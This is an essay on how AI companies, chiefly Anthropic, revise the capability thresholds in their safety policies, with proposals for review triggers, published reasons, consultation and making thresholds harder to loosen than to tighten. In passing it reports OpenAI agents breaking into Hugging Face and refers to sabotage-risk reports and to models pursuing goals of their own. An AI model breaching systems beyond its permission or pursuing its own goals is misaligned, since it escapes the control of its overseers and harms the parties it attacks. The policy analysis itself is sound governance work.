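OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and while it was assessing Astra. It later declared that Astra had reached the existing Critical threshold, so it at least did not avoid that threshold by replacing it first.

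### Learning from experience or loosening a limit as it approaches

When Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy, it said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it. Critics think the company relaxes its rules when they are about to become burdensome.

Anthropic repeatedly revised its threshold for AI research as its models got closer to it. Before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the lower of the threshold's two levels was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. If a model reached that level, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level but that it was becoming hard to be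 sure. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the level and kept only a more demanding one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

The wording then changed twice more. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Some readers had thought it might mean a doubling in researchers' productivity, which would be easier to reach. In July, it added that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. That version took effect on 8 July. METR later found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by a week after that date.

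Each of Anthropic's three revisions to its AI research threshold in 2026 made the threshold harder to reach, or ruled out a reading under which a model would have reached it sooner. A company that was only learning from experience should also sometimes discover that a threshold is too high.

Good evidence also supports the more charitable reading. Anthropic had voluntarily promised a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and published it, so it did part of the work that crossing the old level would have required. It gave a reason for each change in wording. The July reason is sensible, since the threshold was meant to detect progress that feeds on itself, and steady progress does not necessarily do that. Other revisions added restrictions or gave outsiders more power. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the revised threshold.

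That announcement is roughly what one would expect from the argument about honest assessments. Anthropic was willing to say that it had crossed the line after it had reduced the consequences of crossing it. It disclosed this in an amendment to its share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. An amendment eight days earlier had warned that the company might soon meet the threshold and might rewrite the policy, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing.

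GovAI worried less than others about the loss of Anthropic's promise to pause, partly because it had doubted that Anthropic would keep it. Yet CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company has since delayed its latest model by six weeks. Anthropic's chief executive said the delay could continue if safety and security had not improved enough by January. So the company was willing to make a real sacrifice without a binding rule. But it also chose the length of the delay and will decide for itself whether it has made enough progress.

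Anthropic seems to have learned some real lessons, but also to have resolved most of its doubts about AI research in its own favour. Outsiders wouldn't need to know its motives, which they can't see, if the rules for revising limits were better.

### Deciding when to reopen a threshold

ICNIRP promises only to update its guidelines periodically as science advances, and in practice 22 years passed before it did so. AI thresholds need more definite triggers. In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. Other good triggers would be a serious incident, a model reaching a threshold, or a fourfold increase in effective compute since the last review. Triggers based on growth would lead to earlier reviews when progress speeds up.

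A trigger can fail if nobody notices it in time. In its prospectus, Anthropic admitted that it had failed to recognise a significant acceleration until after it happened. A company could allow for this by giving each threshold an expiry date. If nobody reviewed the threshold within six months, a stricter one would replace it automatically, which would give the company a reason to do the review on time.

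Governments also need deadlines for reviewing limits. Amodei wants AI legislation to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with decreasing human involvement. If Congress wrote a particular speed into a statute, changing it would take another act of Congress. It would be better to let an agency change the number, as the European Union has done with its compute threshold. But the FCC has had that power over radio limits for 30 years, and its record suggests that the power alone is not enough. The law should also say how soon the agency must review the number and respond to objections.

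### Publishing reasons and drafts

Publishing reasons is the easiest of ICNIRP's practices to copy, because it takes hours rather than months. Anthropic already keeps a changelog and archives old roadmap goals in their original wording. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal of having, by January 2027, an internal method that finds ways round its safeguards at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. The company reports that it met this goal in October 2026. Because the original wording is still available, anyone can check that the company did not make the goal easier before meeting it.

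The changelog is less complete. GovAI notes that version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explanation. A better entry would state which threshold changed, whether it became stricter or looser, what evidence prompted the change, and whether any existing model would be on a different side of the new threshold. The last item would save readers from comparing dates to find out whether a revision had helped a particular model.

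California's SB 53 requires some of this. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law covers the framework a company uses to comply with it, which may not be the company's better-known policy. It also doesn't provide for anything like the court review in the case against the FCC, where judges examined whether the agency had addressed the evidence in front of it when giving its reasons.

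Public consultation is harder to fit in. ICNIRP released a draft of its guidelines in July 2018, took comments for three months and published the final version in March 2020. If AI models improved ninefold a year, they would improve about 39-fold in those 20 months. They would improve 1.7-fold during the comment period alone, or threefold at twice the normal pace.

A two-week consultation would be more realistic. Models would improve by about 9% in that time at the normal pace and 18% at twice the pace, which a reasonable margin could absorb. Two weeks is short for an outside group with little money, so a company should tell likely critics in advance when a draft is coming. Some details of how attacks work would have to stay private. Anthropic currently has to publish a new version only on or before the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to leave any time for comments.

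### Making it harder to loosen than to tighten

Anthropic uses one procedure for every change to its policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company could instead let the Responsible Scaling Officer tighten a threshold alone and require the trust's consent to loosen one.

A threshold that is too loose may allow harm that nobody can undo, while one that is too strict costs money until somebody corrects it, so the two mistakes justify different treatment. Outsiders also have more reason to distrust a company that loosens its own limit, because it benefits from the change. OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence could loosen as safety methods improve, so the companies would need an agreed standard for showing that the methods had improved.

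If loosening is too difficult, however, companies will be reluctant to adopt strict thresholds. Some early thresholds will be mistaken. Anthropic came to think that its original threshold for models that can copy themselves did not need the safeguards it had attached, and a rule that only allowed tightening would have kept those safeguards in place indefinitely. ICNIRP was able to loosen its guidelines in 2020, when it removed its limit on audible pulses but kept its main safety factors.

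A company could make cautious thresholds easier to adopt by giving them an end date. It might tighten a threshold for three months on weak evidence, then have to justify keeping the stricter limit. This would be an exception to the rule that thresholds get stricter if they aren't reviewed. The company would therefore need to label the change as temporary from the start, so that it couldn't loosen any threshold just by waiting.

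Anthropic says it will try not to make a roadmap goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. This principle would be more useful if it also covered capability thresholds and if someone outside the company judged whether Anthropic had followed it.

### Models already under test

ICNIRP doesn't decide whether a particular phone can go on sale, so it can revise its guidelines without favouring a product it is judging. AI companies write the rules and apply them to their own models, so a company that changes a threshold while testing a model could be favouring that model.

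A complete ban on changing limits while a model is being tested wouldn't work, because a leading developer almost always has a model under test. It could also prevent a company from fixing its rules after an incident. If OpenAI had discovered a gap in its rules after the Hugging Face breach, nobody would have wanted it to wait until Astra's assessment ended to close the gap.

A company could instead judge each model by the thresholds and safeguards in force when its testing began, and apply later changes only if they were stricter. Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Under this rule, it would have had to provide that protection or delay the release. It would also have had to assess models it was already testing in early July 2026 against the older wording of the AI research threshold.

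With versions arriving every few weeks, staff might have to work under several sets of rules at once. Anthropic could limit the confusion by tightening rules immediately and loosening them only on two fixed dates a year.
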